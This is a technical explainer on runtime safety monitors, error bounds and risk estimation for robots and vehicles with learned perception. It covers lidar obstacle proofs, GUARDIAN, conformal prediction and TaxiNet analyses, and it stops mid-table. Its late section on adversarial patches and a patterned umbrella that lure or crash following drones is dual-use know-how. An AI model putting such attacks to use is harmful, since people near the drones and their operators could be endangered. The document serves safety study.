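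### How the lidar algorithm detects an obstacle

A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, each pointing at a fixed angle. At each step of the rotation, the lasers measure a column of points, starting on the road near the car and going outwards and upwards. The Depth Clustering algorithm works up the column and calculates the slope of the line between each point and the one before. The slope is close to 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the algorithm assigns the new point and any points above it in the column to an obstacle.

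The core of the proof concerns two neighbouring beams that hit an upright obstacle. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle has some slope α, and the line between the two points on the obstacle has a slope of 90°. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90° − α. At least one of these changes is 45° or more, far above the threshold of 10°, so the algorithm detects any upright obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit, whatever it looks like. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on whether α exceeds 10°.

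Nobody can give a similar proof for a large image network, because no short list of measurements determines its output. Bansal and colleagues extend theirs to sloping surfaces, obstacles raised off the ground, hills and small errors in the measured range. It holds under these conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a signal. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
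- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam. The roof lidar in Waymo's public dataset takes a reading every 0.136°, so neighbouring readings are about 18 cm apart at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of that lidar meets the road 6.7 m away, so anything closer needs another lidar mounted lower down.
- The obstacle's surface must rise more steeply than 10°, or the algorithm takes it for road.

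The beams spread out with distance, so more distant obstacles must be taller for the algorithm to be certain to detect them. For the lidar in Waymo's dataset, the minimum height stays below half a metre out to 75 m.

### When the safety layer brakes

Whenever new detections arrive from Apollo or the lidar algorithm, the safety layer goes through the lidar's obstacles:

1. It checks whether Apollo's detections cover the obstacle. If they do, it moves on to the next.
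2. If they don't, it works out where the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, given its speed and the fastest it could accelerate.
3. If any of those positions overlaps the car's planned path, it applies the emergency brake.

The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Let D be that distance minus a safety margin, a the braking rate and L the longest computing delay. The stopping-distance formula, solved for speed, gives the limit:

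v ≤ √((a·L)² + 2a·D) − a·L

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with a coarser, 32-laser lidar. The obstacle was the back of a saloon car, which they took to be 0.75 m high, and they set a at 7.5 m/s² and L at 10 ms. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. These values imply that D is only about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m.

The limit drops to 13 m/s on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s². By the coefficients that Bansal and colleagues use, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, which would lower the limit to about 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s respectively. The 10 ms also looks too short, since the longest times they measured for the two parts of the safety layer add up to 48 ms, not counting any wait for the next scan. Using 48 ms has a smaller effect, lowering the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

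### Tests of Perception Simplex

In the simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away. The team deleted the vehicle from Apollo's output to imitate a missed detection. They compared the safety layer's results with runs in which the car braked fully from the start, the best that any safety system could achieve. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were identical. Collisions could still happen at these speeds, because a car that starts at 15 m/s and 10 m away needs 15 m to stop. Above 17.71 m/s, the car collided more often with the safety layer than with immediate full braking, though the safety layer still stopped it safely in some runs.

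Bansal and colleagues also ran the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, which together contained 98,224 labelled objects. They removed objects closer than the point where the first beam reaches the ground and those that posed no risk of collision, leaving 7,565. An automatic check found that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and found no missed obstacles. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or misplaced, and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had detected in two pieces.

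This is good evidence that the proof describes real lidar data in clear weather, but weaker evidence of how often the algorithm fails. Successive frames show the same objects, so the sample has far fewer than 7,565 independent tests, and the designers themselves judged the doubtful cases.

### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. A cyclist coming the other way, or a child who runs out from between parked cars, may leave too little room to stop, though the safety layer would still brake and reduce the impact. The guarantee also excludes obstacles below the chosen height. A person lying in the road, like the woman in the Cruise collision, is lower than 0.75 m, so a designer who wants to protect people in that position has to choose a lower height and accept a lower speed.

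The proof also covers only the separation of obstacle points from ground points. Depth Clustering then removes noise and groups the points into obstacles, and a fault in either step could still make it miss an obstacle. The proof doesn't establish how often the algorithm reports an obstacle that doesn't exist. In one simulated drive past a vehicle in the adjacent lane, such false alarms caused some extra braking but hardly slowed the car.

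The most important case the design omits is an obstacle that the main software detects but handles wrongly. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as one reason for their work, yet their design might not have prevented it. Uber's software had detected the woman and was tracking her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. If those detections count as covering her, the safety layer moves on to the next obstacle at step 1 and never brakes for her. Bansal and colleagues accept this consequence in their own example, in which the safety layer releases the brakes once the main software detects a deer, even if the car then hits it. They reason that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic.

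A stricter safety layer could brake for everything on a collision course, whether or not the main software had detected it. That would probably have slowed the Uber car, but it would also cause more needless stops.

No version of this channel replaces the perception classifier. The lidar detects cones as obstacles but the gap between two cones as open road, so a car could still drive through it into a closed lane. It also detects an officer with a raised hand only as an obstacle, so the car would avoid the officer without recognizing the signal.

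### Allowing for the error

The other approach keeps the learned estimate but assumes that it is wrong by up to a stated amount. Let x̂ be the estimated state of the machine, such as its distance from a wall, and suppose that the true state is never more than ε away. The monitor doesn't know which state within ε is the true one, so it accepts a command u only if the command is safe for all of them:

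V(f(s, u)) ≥ 0 for every state s with |s − x̂| ≤ ε

Here f(s, u) is the state the machine reaches from s under command u, and V, like the barrier function h described earlier, is negative only outside the recoverable set. The true state is one of the states s, so the command is safe for it too. Engineers can add the same requirement to a barrier-function filter.

For the drone flying straight at a wall, the worst state in the set is the closest one. If the estimated distance is d̂, the wall may be only d̂ − ε away. The error therefore adds directly to the stopping distance, as the position error did in the geofence's margin. At 5 m/s, with an ε of 1 m, the drone must start braking at an estimated 6.2 m. If its speed may also be 0.5 m/s higher than measured, that adds almost another metre. With its operator at an estimated 6 m, the drone may approach at these speeds:

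| ε | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 m/s (the cap) |
| 1 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 2 m | 4.3 m/s |
| 4 m | 2.9 m/s |

This works only for a quantity that the software has estimated. If the detector misses the operator, there is no d̂ from which to subtract ε. The designer then has to assume that there may be an obstacle anywhere the sensors haven't confirmed to be empty. Perception Simplex applies this assumption by limiting the car to speeds at which it could stop for an obstacle just beyond the distance at which detection is certain.

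Many filters check safety only at the estimated state, with an added margin for error. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that such filters tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Filters that check the whole set of possible states instead become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle. If a post may be slightly left or right of a drone's path, neither a left nor a right turn is safe for every state in the set, so the drone has to stop even though either turn would probably have worked.

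### GUARDIAN

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, apply the full condition to machines that estimate their state with a neural network. They compute V in advance by treating disturbances such as wind as an opponent who always makes the worst possible move. While the machine runs, their filter repeats these steps:

1. Verification software takes the current image and calculates a range that contains every output the network could give if no pixel changed by more than a set amount.
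2. The filter widens this range by the largest error that the network makes on unaltered images.
3. It passes the planned command if the command is safe for every state in the widened range. Otherwise it substitutes the command with the best worst case.

The proof that the machine stays safe assumes that it starts in a recoverable state and that both error bounds are right. It also assumes that near the edge of the recoverable set, the same steering direction helps in every state in the range. For example, an aircraft near the right edge of a runway should steer left. If the range is so wide that the aircraft could be near either edge, no single direction is right for every state and the proof no longer applies. The filter has to check for this while it runs.

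In the main test, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. Its network estimated position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels. When Rober and colleagues altered the pixels to mislead the network, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. They also sampled 100,000 other paths consistent with the images, and none left the runway. For about 3 m, the range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, but the filter commanded the sharpest possible turn, which was correct for every position the aircraft could actually have been in. Each calculation took 32 ms, well within the 100 ms between commands.

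In a second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, and an attacker could slightly falsify each distance. The vehicle left a 10 by 10 m square in some runs with an ordinary filter, but stayed inside in every run with GUARDIAN. GUARDIAN was more conservative where the landmarks' arrangement made the position estimate easier to disturb.

All these tests were simulations with small networks. An 8-by-16 image has 128 pixels, while an image from a car's camera has millions. Verification takes longer for larger networks, and the computation needed for V grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. The method is therefore plausible for a taxiing aircraft, whose state is three numbers, but far from able to handle a street full of pedestrians.

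### Acting on the riskiest possibility

A filter can also change the controller's input instead of its command. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares the two designs for small drones with unreliable satellite positioning. Both start from the same worst-case state, but one uses it to correct the command, while the other gives it to the learned controller in place of the measurement.

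Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the second design for a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. For each output of the perception software, a second network produces a set of true states that could have led to it. The program selects the riskiest of these states, such as the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead, and passes it to the ordinary controller. In the drone example, the controller would receive d̂ − ε in place of d̂.

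The method depends on three assumptions. The controller must be safe when it has perfect information. An action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one, which holds for braking behind another car but not for choosing a side on which to pass a post. Finally, the set must always contain the true state.

Miao and colleagues tested three steering controllers on three tracks in six kinds of weather, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect information from the simulator, the car was safe in all of them. With real perception networks, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies, but in the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect information.

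In the remaining 12, the true state had fallen outside the set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If every miss caused a crash, the chance of 100 independent successes in a row would be about 0.01%. Most misses evidently did no harm, perhaps because they were brief or because the riskiest state in the set was still cautious enough. The controller also made a large difference. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering method but only 6 with another, although the perception networks were the same. A tolerant controller can apparently make up for some errors that the set fails to cover.

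### Where ε comes from

Each of these guarantees depends on ε, and none of the filters can check whether ε is right. Engineers obtain ε in three main ways.

Network verification proves that if no pixel changes by more than a stated amount, the network's output stays within a calculated range. It doesn't prove that the range contains the true value. Suppose a person stands 8 m away and the network reports 20 m. Verification may prove that small changes to the image keep the output between 19.7 and 20.3 m. The proof would be correct but useless, because the range excludes the true distance. GUARDIAN therefore has to add the network's ordinary error, which comes from measurements.

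The developer gets that error from calibration data, which are examples with known answers that the network wasn't trained on. The developer runs the network on them, takes the largest error, and may add a margin. This alone doesn't guarantee a bound for the next example, whose error may be larger than all the others. Miao and colleagues trained their second network on about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving, and the sets it produced still failed to contain the true value in nearly 9% of the test cases.

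Conformal prediction is a way of turning calibration data into a stated probability. The developer collects n examples, calculates the error for each and sorts the errors by size. To cover a share 1 − α of new cases, ε is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up

With 199 examples and an α of 5%, ε is the 190th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190. The argument holds for any network, though a bad network gets a large ε. For 99.9% coverage, the developer needs at least 999 examples.

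For a classifier, the same method gives a set of labels, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", that contains the true one with the stated probability. The planner can then choose an action that is safe for every label in the set. The method can also limit missed detections. The developer records the detector's confidence for each person in the calibration data and sets the detection threshold low enough to include, say, 99.9% of them. If the detector produces no candidate for more than one person in 1,000, no threshold will achieve this.

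The probability is an average over all cases, so it can hide low coverage in a dangerous minority of them. Suppose one image in ten was taken at night. An ε that covers 99% of the daytime images and only 59% of the night-time ones covers 95% overall. Developers can calibrate day and night separately, but they have to know in advance which conditions matter and collect enough examples of each.

The guarantee also applies only to individual decisions. At ten decisions a second, 99.9% coverage still allows an average of 36 errors larger than ε per hour, and they may occur consecutively. A developer can instead calibrate on the largest error in each flight, which gives a guarantee for whole flights. But each flight then counts as one example, so 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 flights.

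### When the surroundings change

Suppose the drone's developer calibrates it in clear weather and finds an ε of 1 m. In fog, the network overestimates the distance to a wall by 4 m. The monitor acts at an estimated 6.2 m, exactly as its inequality requires, but the wall is only 2.2 m away, and the drone hits it at 4.2 m/s.

Fog affects the three sources of ε differently. The verified range remains mathematically correct, but it covers pixel changes only up to a stated amount, and fog changes the pixels by far more. The largest calibration error was measured on clear images, so it doesn't describe errors in fog. Conformal prediction loses its probability guarantee, because a foggy image doesn't come from the same distribution as the clear ones and its error is likely to be larger than most of theirs.

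*ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that earlier measurement-robust filters assume a fixed bound on the perception error, and proposes a filter that adapts when measurements differ from the training data. The filter can adapt only if it detects that difference, so it may miss a large error that the network makes on an ordinary-looking image.

Another remedy is to keep recalibrating during operation, so that ε grows when recent errors have been large. This requires the true answers, which a drone can often get a moment later, for example when a short-range sensor measures the distance to a wall that the camera had estimated from farther away. But if the detector misses a person and no other sensor detects them, the system records no error, so ε can stay small while the drone flies towards them.

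## Estimating how often errors cause harm

A perception error causes harm only if the machine then does something dangerous. How often that happens depends on the classifier, the controller, and the machine's speed and position. Engineers can estimate the frequency by calculating the chance that the machine reaches an unsafe state. The calculation combines a model of the machine's motion with the confusion matrix, which tabulates the classifier's errors by class.

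### A chain with three states

Suppose a machine follows a marked route and is always on course, off course or out of bounds. Once a second, its classifier labels a camera image "on course" or "off course". The developer tests the classifier on 1,000 images with these results:

| True state | Labelled "on course" | Labelled "off course" |
|---|---|---|
| On course (900 images) | 855 (95%) | 45 (5%) |
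| Off course (100 images) | 5 (5%) | 95 (95%) |

Each row gives the chance of each label in one true state. The controller acts on the label, not the true state. After "on course" it drives straight, and after "off course" it steers to the middle of the route, which does no harm if the machine is already there. Gusts push the machine off course in 2% of the seconds it spends on course. Once off course, steering brings it back within a second, but driving straight takes it out of bounds.

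| From | To on course | To off course | To out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On course | 98% | 2% | 0 |
| Off course | 95% | 0 | 5% |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. Let aₙ be the chance that the machine goes out of bounds within n seconds if it starts on course, and bₙ the same chance if it starts off course. Both are zero for n = 0, and after that

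aₙ = 0.98·aₙ₋₁ + 0.02·bₙ₋₁

bₙ = 0.95·aₙ₋₁ + 0.05

After one second, a is still zero and b is 5%. After two seconds, a is 0.02 × 5% = 0.1%. It reaches 0.9% after ten seconds and 9.3% after 100. On average the machine lasts 1,020 seconds, or 17 minutes.

### Equal accuracy, different risk

This classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 images correctly. A second classifier with the same 95% accuracy could mislabel 10 on-course images and 40 off-course images. It would then miss 40% of the off-course images, so the 5% in the chain would become 40%, and the chance of going out of bounds within 100 seconds would rise from 9.3% to 54%.

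A simple way to allow for this is to weight each kind of error by how harmful it is and add up the weighted counts. If a missed "off course" is 100 times as harmful as a needless correction, the first classifier scores 45 + 5 × 100 = 545 and the second scores 10 + 40 × 100 = 4,010.

Researchers have made similar corrections to recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a detector that finds two of the four objects in an image. Its recall is 0.5 whichever two it misses, though missing the nearest vehicle is far more dangerous than missing a distant one, so the paper proposes a metric that accounts for collision risk. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also scores detectors by how dangerous their misses are and how late they detect objects. In one of its comparisons, a result with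 a recall of 0.35 has a higher safety score (0.58) than one with a recall of 0.50 (0.47).

Assigning a fixed severity to each error is still a simplification, because the same error can be harmless at low speed and fatal at high speed. A Markov chain that includes speed lets analysts calculate the consequences of an error instead of assuming them.

### Stopping for a pedestrian

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray built such a chain for a car approaching a place where a pedestrian may be on the pavement. They wrote the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The car must stop just before a pedestrian, must not stop at that point if no pedestrian is present, and must not stop earlier. For every state of the car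 and every possible label, their program looks up the controller's action and adds the label's probability to that of the resulting move. A model checker, a program that analyses all the chain's paths, then computes the probability that the car meets each requirement.

In their illustrative confusion matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 frames out of 15, as another object in 2 and as an empty pavement in 3. The car can change its speed by one cell per step in each step. If it starts at ten cells per step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells while stopping, which is exactly the room it has. It must therefore slow down at every step. Either "pedestrian" or "other object" makes it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop at the end, so the chance of stopping is

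(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

Badithela and colleagues print this probability as 0.895, evidently with the decimal point misplaced. So a classifier that is right two times out of three stops the car about one time in eleven. At a top speed of one cell per step, a single correct label at the right moment is enough to stop it.

They also varied recall together with precision, the share of "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Higher recall with lower precision made the car stop for more pedestrians, but also stop more often when no pedestrian was there. No setting was best for all the requirements, so the designer has to decide how many needless stops to accept for each additional pedestrian the car stops for.

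### TaxiNet

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for steering aircraft along taxiways. It estimated how often the network's errors would lead to an accident, whereas the Collins taxiing demonstration relied on independent monitors to catch a network's errors.

TaxiNet estimates two quantities from each camera image: the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The team divided the distance into five ranges and the angle into three, which turns the network into a classifier. They then compared its output with the true values for 11,108 images. It chose the right range for 62% of the distances and 70% of the headings. The errors in heading were very uneven:

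| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0 |
| Right (1,972) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The most dangerous cell for the heading is probably the one with 10.7%, where the aircraft is pointing right and the network estimates left, because the controller may then turn the aircraft further right.

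The team checked whether the aircraft always stays within 8 m of the centreline, beyond which it would leave the taxiway, and never turns more than 35° away from it. They also added a runtime check. Using 5,554 other images, they searched for patterns of activity inside the network that accompany large errors. If an image produces such a pattern, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the test images passed the runtime check.

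The counts and program published by Păsăreanu and colleagues are enough to calculate the probabilities for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, heading straight, and makes three moves. The ranges in brackets are rough 95% bounds, calculated from the same counts on the assumption that every image is an independent sample.

| Within three moves | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
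| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% (0.8 to 1.0%) | 0.4% (0.3 to 0.5%) |
| Turns more than 35° | 1.7% (1.5 to 2.0%) | 0.8% (0.6 to 0.9%) |

In the team's own confidence analysis, which used a more careful method at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the check also narrowed the intervals. The analysis took so much computation that the team could not extend it beyond these three moves within two hours. Without confidence bounds, the model checker analyzed 29 moves in under a tenth of a second.

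The check halved the risk, even though it improved accuracy by only 3 percentage points for distance and 6 for heading, because it made particular errors less common. Among images that passed, the network mistook a right heading for a left one in 4.8% of cases, compared with 10.7% without the check.

### A separate model for bright and dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the bright TaxiNet images from the dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They built one chain for each condition and calculated the chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting straight and centred.

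| Light in the two periods | Highest chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model overstates the risk in daylight tenfold and badly understates it in the dark. In the model, the light changes at random from one step to the next, but a real aircraft usually taxis entirely in daylight or entirely in the dark. An airline that saw only the 30.7% figure would probably reject the system, even though it might have considered using it in good light.

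The order of the periods matters because the aircraft starts each one where it ended the previous one. For each period, the method therefore stores the chance of failure from every starting state and the chances of ending in each of the other states. Multiplying these gives the result for any sequence of periods without analysing the whole journey again.

If nobody knows the sequence of periods in advance, the engineer can look for a set of starting conditions from which any kind of period fails with probability at most ε and, if it doesn't fail, ends within the same set. The risk of failure over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. If ε is 1%, the risk over ten periods is at most 9.6%.

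Watson and colleagues also modelled a small racing car that uses a laser scanner. For a car that started well, the highest chance of failure was 7% on a loop of right turns and 34% on a loop of left turns. A single figure for the car's perception would not have shown this difference either. But their model assumes that the controller is always told correctly which kind of track segment it is on. A real car would have to work that out and could get it wrong.

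### Test data that don't represent use

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples of what the aircraft will encounter in use. If they aren't, the predicted chance of failure can be wrong even if the calculation is correct. A developer who tested TaxiNet only in bright light would predict a 3% chance of failure, but the chance after dark would be 55%. The confidence bounds don't account for this error, because they cover only random variation in which images were sampled. Testing on more bright images would narrow the bounds around the wrong number.

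*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test the assumption. The developer first calculates a range for each probability in the confusion matrix and finds the highest chance of failure that these ranges allow. The developer then collects labelled data in the new surroundings and estimates how likely the new probabilities are to lie inside the old ranges. The result is a minimum chance of safety and a level of confidence in it, such as 90% confidence that at least 95% of journeys are safe.

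This gives a confidence value for each state, and the developer has to combine these values. Peper and colleagues recommend the median, because states with little data would otherwise lower the result. However, the median does not reflect how low the values are in the worse half of the states, and a machine is likely to have little data from its most dangerous states because it seldom visits them.

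### Errors that persist

The chains also assume that each error depends only on the machine's current state, not on whether the last image was misclassified. Real errors often persist from one image to the next, as they do with gestures, so this assumption can make the calculated risk too low or too high.

An estimate that treats errors as independent understates the risk if harm requires several errors in a row. Persistent errors produce such runs more often than independent ones, which is also why they pass a decision filter so much more often.

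Treating every label as a new draw overestimates the risk if labels actually persist and safety requires many correct ones in a row. The fast car in the pedestrian example needs ten suitable labels to stop, which it gets in 9% of approaches if every label is a new draw. If the first label instead lasted for the whole approach, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which happens in 67% of approaches.

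TaxiNet's runtime check also depends on the assumption that failures are independent. If they are, and 18% of images fail the check, ten failures in a row happen about 3 times in 100 million. But consecutive pictures of the same sunlit puddle will often get the same result, so the system would probably abort much more often.

An engineer can add the cause of the persistence to the state. If the cause is lighting, for example, the engineer can use separate chains for bright and dark conditions. This method works only for causes that somebody has identified and measured.

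### States that are too coarse

To build a chain, the engineer divides continuous quantities such as distance into ranges and gives each range a single error rate. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the model of a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle. The paper's synthetic detector has a 27% chance of detecting the obstacle at 45 m, 50% at 35 m and 73% at 25 m. A model with one range from 25 to 45 m would use about 50% throughout, which is too high at the longer distances, so it would predict early detection and braking more often than they happen.

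Narrower ranges reduce this error but leave fewer test images in each, so the measured rates become less certain. To allow for both problems, Cleaveland and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each range, then widen it by the amount the detection rate seems to change within the range. In their test with the synthetic detector, where the car started 50 m away at 20 m/s, the widened intervals gave safety estimates that included the true value at every range width tried. Without the widening, the estimates included it only when the ranges were very narrow. The guarantee still assumes that the fitted curve doesn't understate how fast the detection rate changes.

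Another way to avoid coarse states is to simulate the whole machine many times and count the failures. *SAVER* (2024) does this for TaxiNet with random noise added to the images. An aircraft that started 5 m from the centreline had less than the required 90% probability of getting within 1 m of it over the next 100 m. One of the two statistical methods needed only 126 simulated runs, but a 90% requirement is very lenient. Estimating the probability of rare failures takes far more runs, and the simulator has to be realistic.

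### The 3/n rule

The most direct evidence is to operate the machine and count harmful events. Suppose they happen independently at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of getting through n hours without one is e^(−r·n). This falls to 5% when r·n is about 3, so if no event happens in n hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r ≤ 3/n

To show that the rate is below one event per 100,000 hours, a developer needs 300,000 hours without an event. One drone flying continuously would take 34 years to log those hours, and 100 drones flying eight hours a day would take just over a year. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

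A drone that only just meets the target will probably fail such a test. If its true rate is exactly one event per 100,000 hours, it has a 95% chance of at least one event in 300,000 hours. To have an even chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about one event per 433,000 hours. The result also applies only to the conditions and software tested, so strictly speaking, a retrained classifier needs a new test.

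The rule also applies to individual cells of a confusion matrix. TaxiNet never placed the aircraft right of the centreline in the 398 images taken from the far left, which supports an upper bound of 3/398, or about 0.75%, on the rate of that error.

### Sharing the burden with a monitor

An independent monitor or limiter can make the testing manageable. Suppose the target is again one harmful event per 100,000 hours, and the monitor fails on at most one in 1,000 dangerous commands. The classifier may then issue one dangerous command per 100 hours. To show that its rate is no higher, the developer needs 300 hours of testing without a dangerous command. The 3/n rule also applies to trials, so showing the monitor's failure rate takes 3,000 tests without a failure. If engineers can inject a wrong command every minute on a test field, those tests take 50 hours. Each bound holds with 95% confidence,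 so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is as reliable during the classifier's real errors as it was in the tests:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the monitor fails when one occurs

If 1% of the dangerous commands come from low sun that also blinds the monitor, that common-cause failure alone produces one harmful event per 10,000 hours, ten times the target rate. The 3,000 tests would not reveal this failure if engineers ran them all at midday.

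Measuring the second factor in ordinary use would bring back the original testing burden. The developer would need 3,000 real dangerous commands, all contained, which would take 300,000 hours to collect at one per 100 hours. Evidence of independence therefore has to come mostly from the design and deliberate tests. Engineers can list every sensor, power supply, processor and piece of code that the monitor and classifier share, and test the monitor in the conditions where the classifier fails most often.

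A speed cap in separate firmware passes this test fairly easily because it doesn't need to perceive anything. Other monitors have more in common with the classifier. In a version of the TaxiNet chain in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety monitor's rules use the network's estimates of position and heading. Such a monitor can catch a suspicious combination of estimates but not a plausible wrong estimate, so the developer can't multiply the network's and the monitor's failure rates as if they were independent.

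## Errors caused by an attacker

The calculations so far treat a classifier's errors as accidents. The drone in the running example gets 2% of its decisions wrong, often when nobody is in the way. An attacker can make errors frequent and persistent, and can time them to occur when, for example, the operator is standing in front of the drone. An ordinary test set contains no pictures made to mislead the classifier, so the 2% doesn't indicate how often it will be wrong under attack.

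### Filters and limiters under attack

If errors are rare and independent, a filter that waits for five identical decisions passes a false order about once in 9,000 hours. Now suppose that someone shows the camera a pattern that the classifier labels "forward" with probability p in each decision. On average, a run of k such labels is complete after

(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)·pᵏ) decisions

With a filter length k of 5 decisions, a pattern that works half the time needs 62 decisions, or 6.2 s, to pass the filter, and one that works 90% of the time needs about 0.7 s. Doubling k to 10 raises these times to 3.4 minutes and 1.9 s, so a longer filter helps mainly against weak patterns. It also delays every genuine command by another half second. A confidence threshold helps little if the attacker has designed the pattern to produce high confidence.

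A command limiter applies the same cap to a deliberate error as to an accidental one. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) bases a design method on this. It assumes that the attacker chooses the commands and calculates an ellipse that contains every state the machine could reach. The designer tightens the limits until the ellipse no longer touches any dangerous state. In the paper's example, the attacker could reach some of the dangerous states under the actuators' own limits but none under the tighter limits.

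*Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) puts a filter in front of the actuators for the same purpose. Its long-run bound is guaranteed to exist if both the machine and the filter are stable, meaning they settle again after a disturbance. A drone's position isn't stable, because the drone doesn't drift back when a false "forward" command ends. If its speed is capped at 1 m/s, a minute of false commands can move it 60 m. A cap on total distance, like the one suggested after the 737 MAX crashes, would stop it sooner, provided the operator confirms with something the attacker can't imitate, such as a button.

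### Printed patterns that move drones

Some drones follow a person without needing gestures. A network estimates where the person is, and the controller keeps the drone at a set distance from them. A printed pattern that misleads the network therefore causes the controller to move the drone.

Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed mounting such a pattern on a second drone and tested the idea on a public set of images. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, then flew it. The victim was a small quadcopter that follows a person, and the attacking drone tried to draw it along a curve 1 m wide. They measured how far the victim was from that curve on average:

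| Who was in the flight space with the victim | Mean distance from the attacker's curve |
|---|---|
| A person | 0.57 m |
| The attacking drone | 0.47 m |
| Both | 0.34 m |

The effect looks modest, since the attack alone brought the victim only 10 cm closer to the curve than it came without an attack. In the last test, the person's path happened to help. The printed sheets also caused so much drag that the attacking drone could not move fast. Hanfeld and colleagues describe no monitor or filter that could have intervened.

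In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) report much larger movements caused by a patterned umbrella. The drones they studied draw a box around the person in each image and fly so as to keep the box the same size. The pattern makes the tracker lock onto a small part of the umbrella, which shrinks the box. The software interprets this as the person moving away, so the drone flies closer. If the box remains half the size it should be at each distance, the drone halves its distance to the person.

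The team flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowledge of their software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Xie and colleagues captured the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, which has a range of nine metres. In one flight, that drone approached at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s. All three drones ran their makers' own software, including any checks it contains. The team suspects that the Mini 4 Pro has a check on its tracker that the two lighter drones lack. Ten flights per drone give only rough rates, and only one of the team's umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. In separate tests on trackers whose networks the team knew, the best umbrellas brought the drone within half a metre every time,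 but a person carried the drone by hand, so no flight safeguard could act.

A separate distance sensor could probably have prevented the crashes, since it doesn't depend on the box. It wouldn't have prevented the capture unless it kept the drone more than 9 m away. Xie and colleagues point out that someone being followed by a stalker's drone could also use the umbrella in self-defence.

### Checks for implausible tracking

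A plausibility check compares the tracker's output with what a real person could do. Xie and colleagues tested two such checks on recorded video. PercepGuard checks whether the tracker's bounding box moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with that of a separate person detector and checks the body's pose.

| Scene | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
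|---|---|---|
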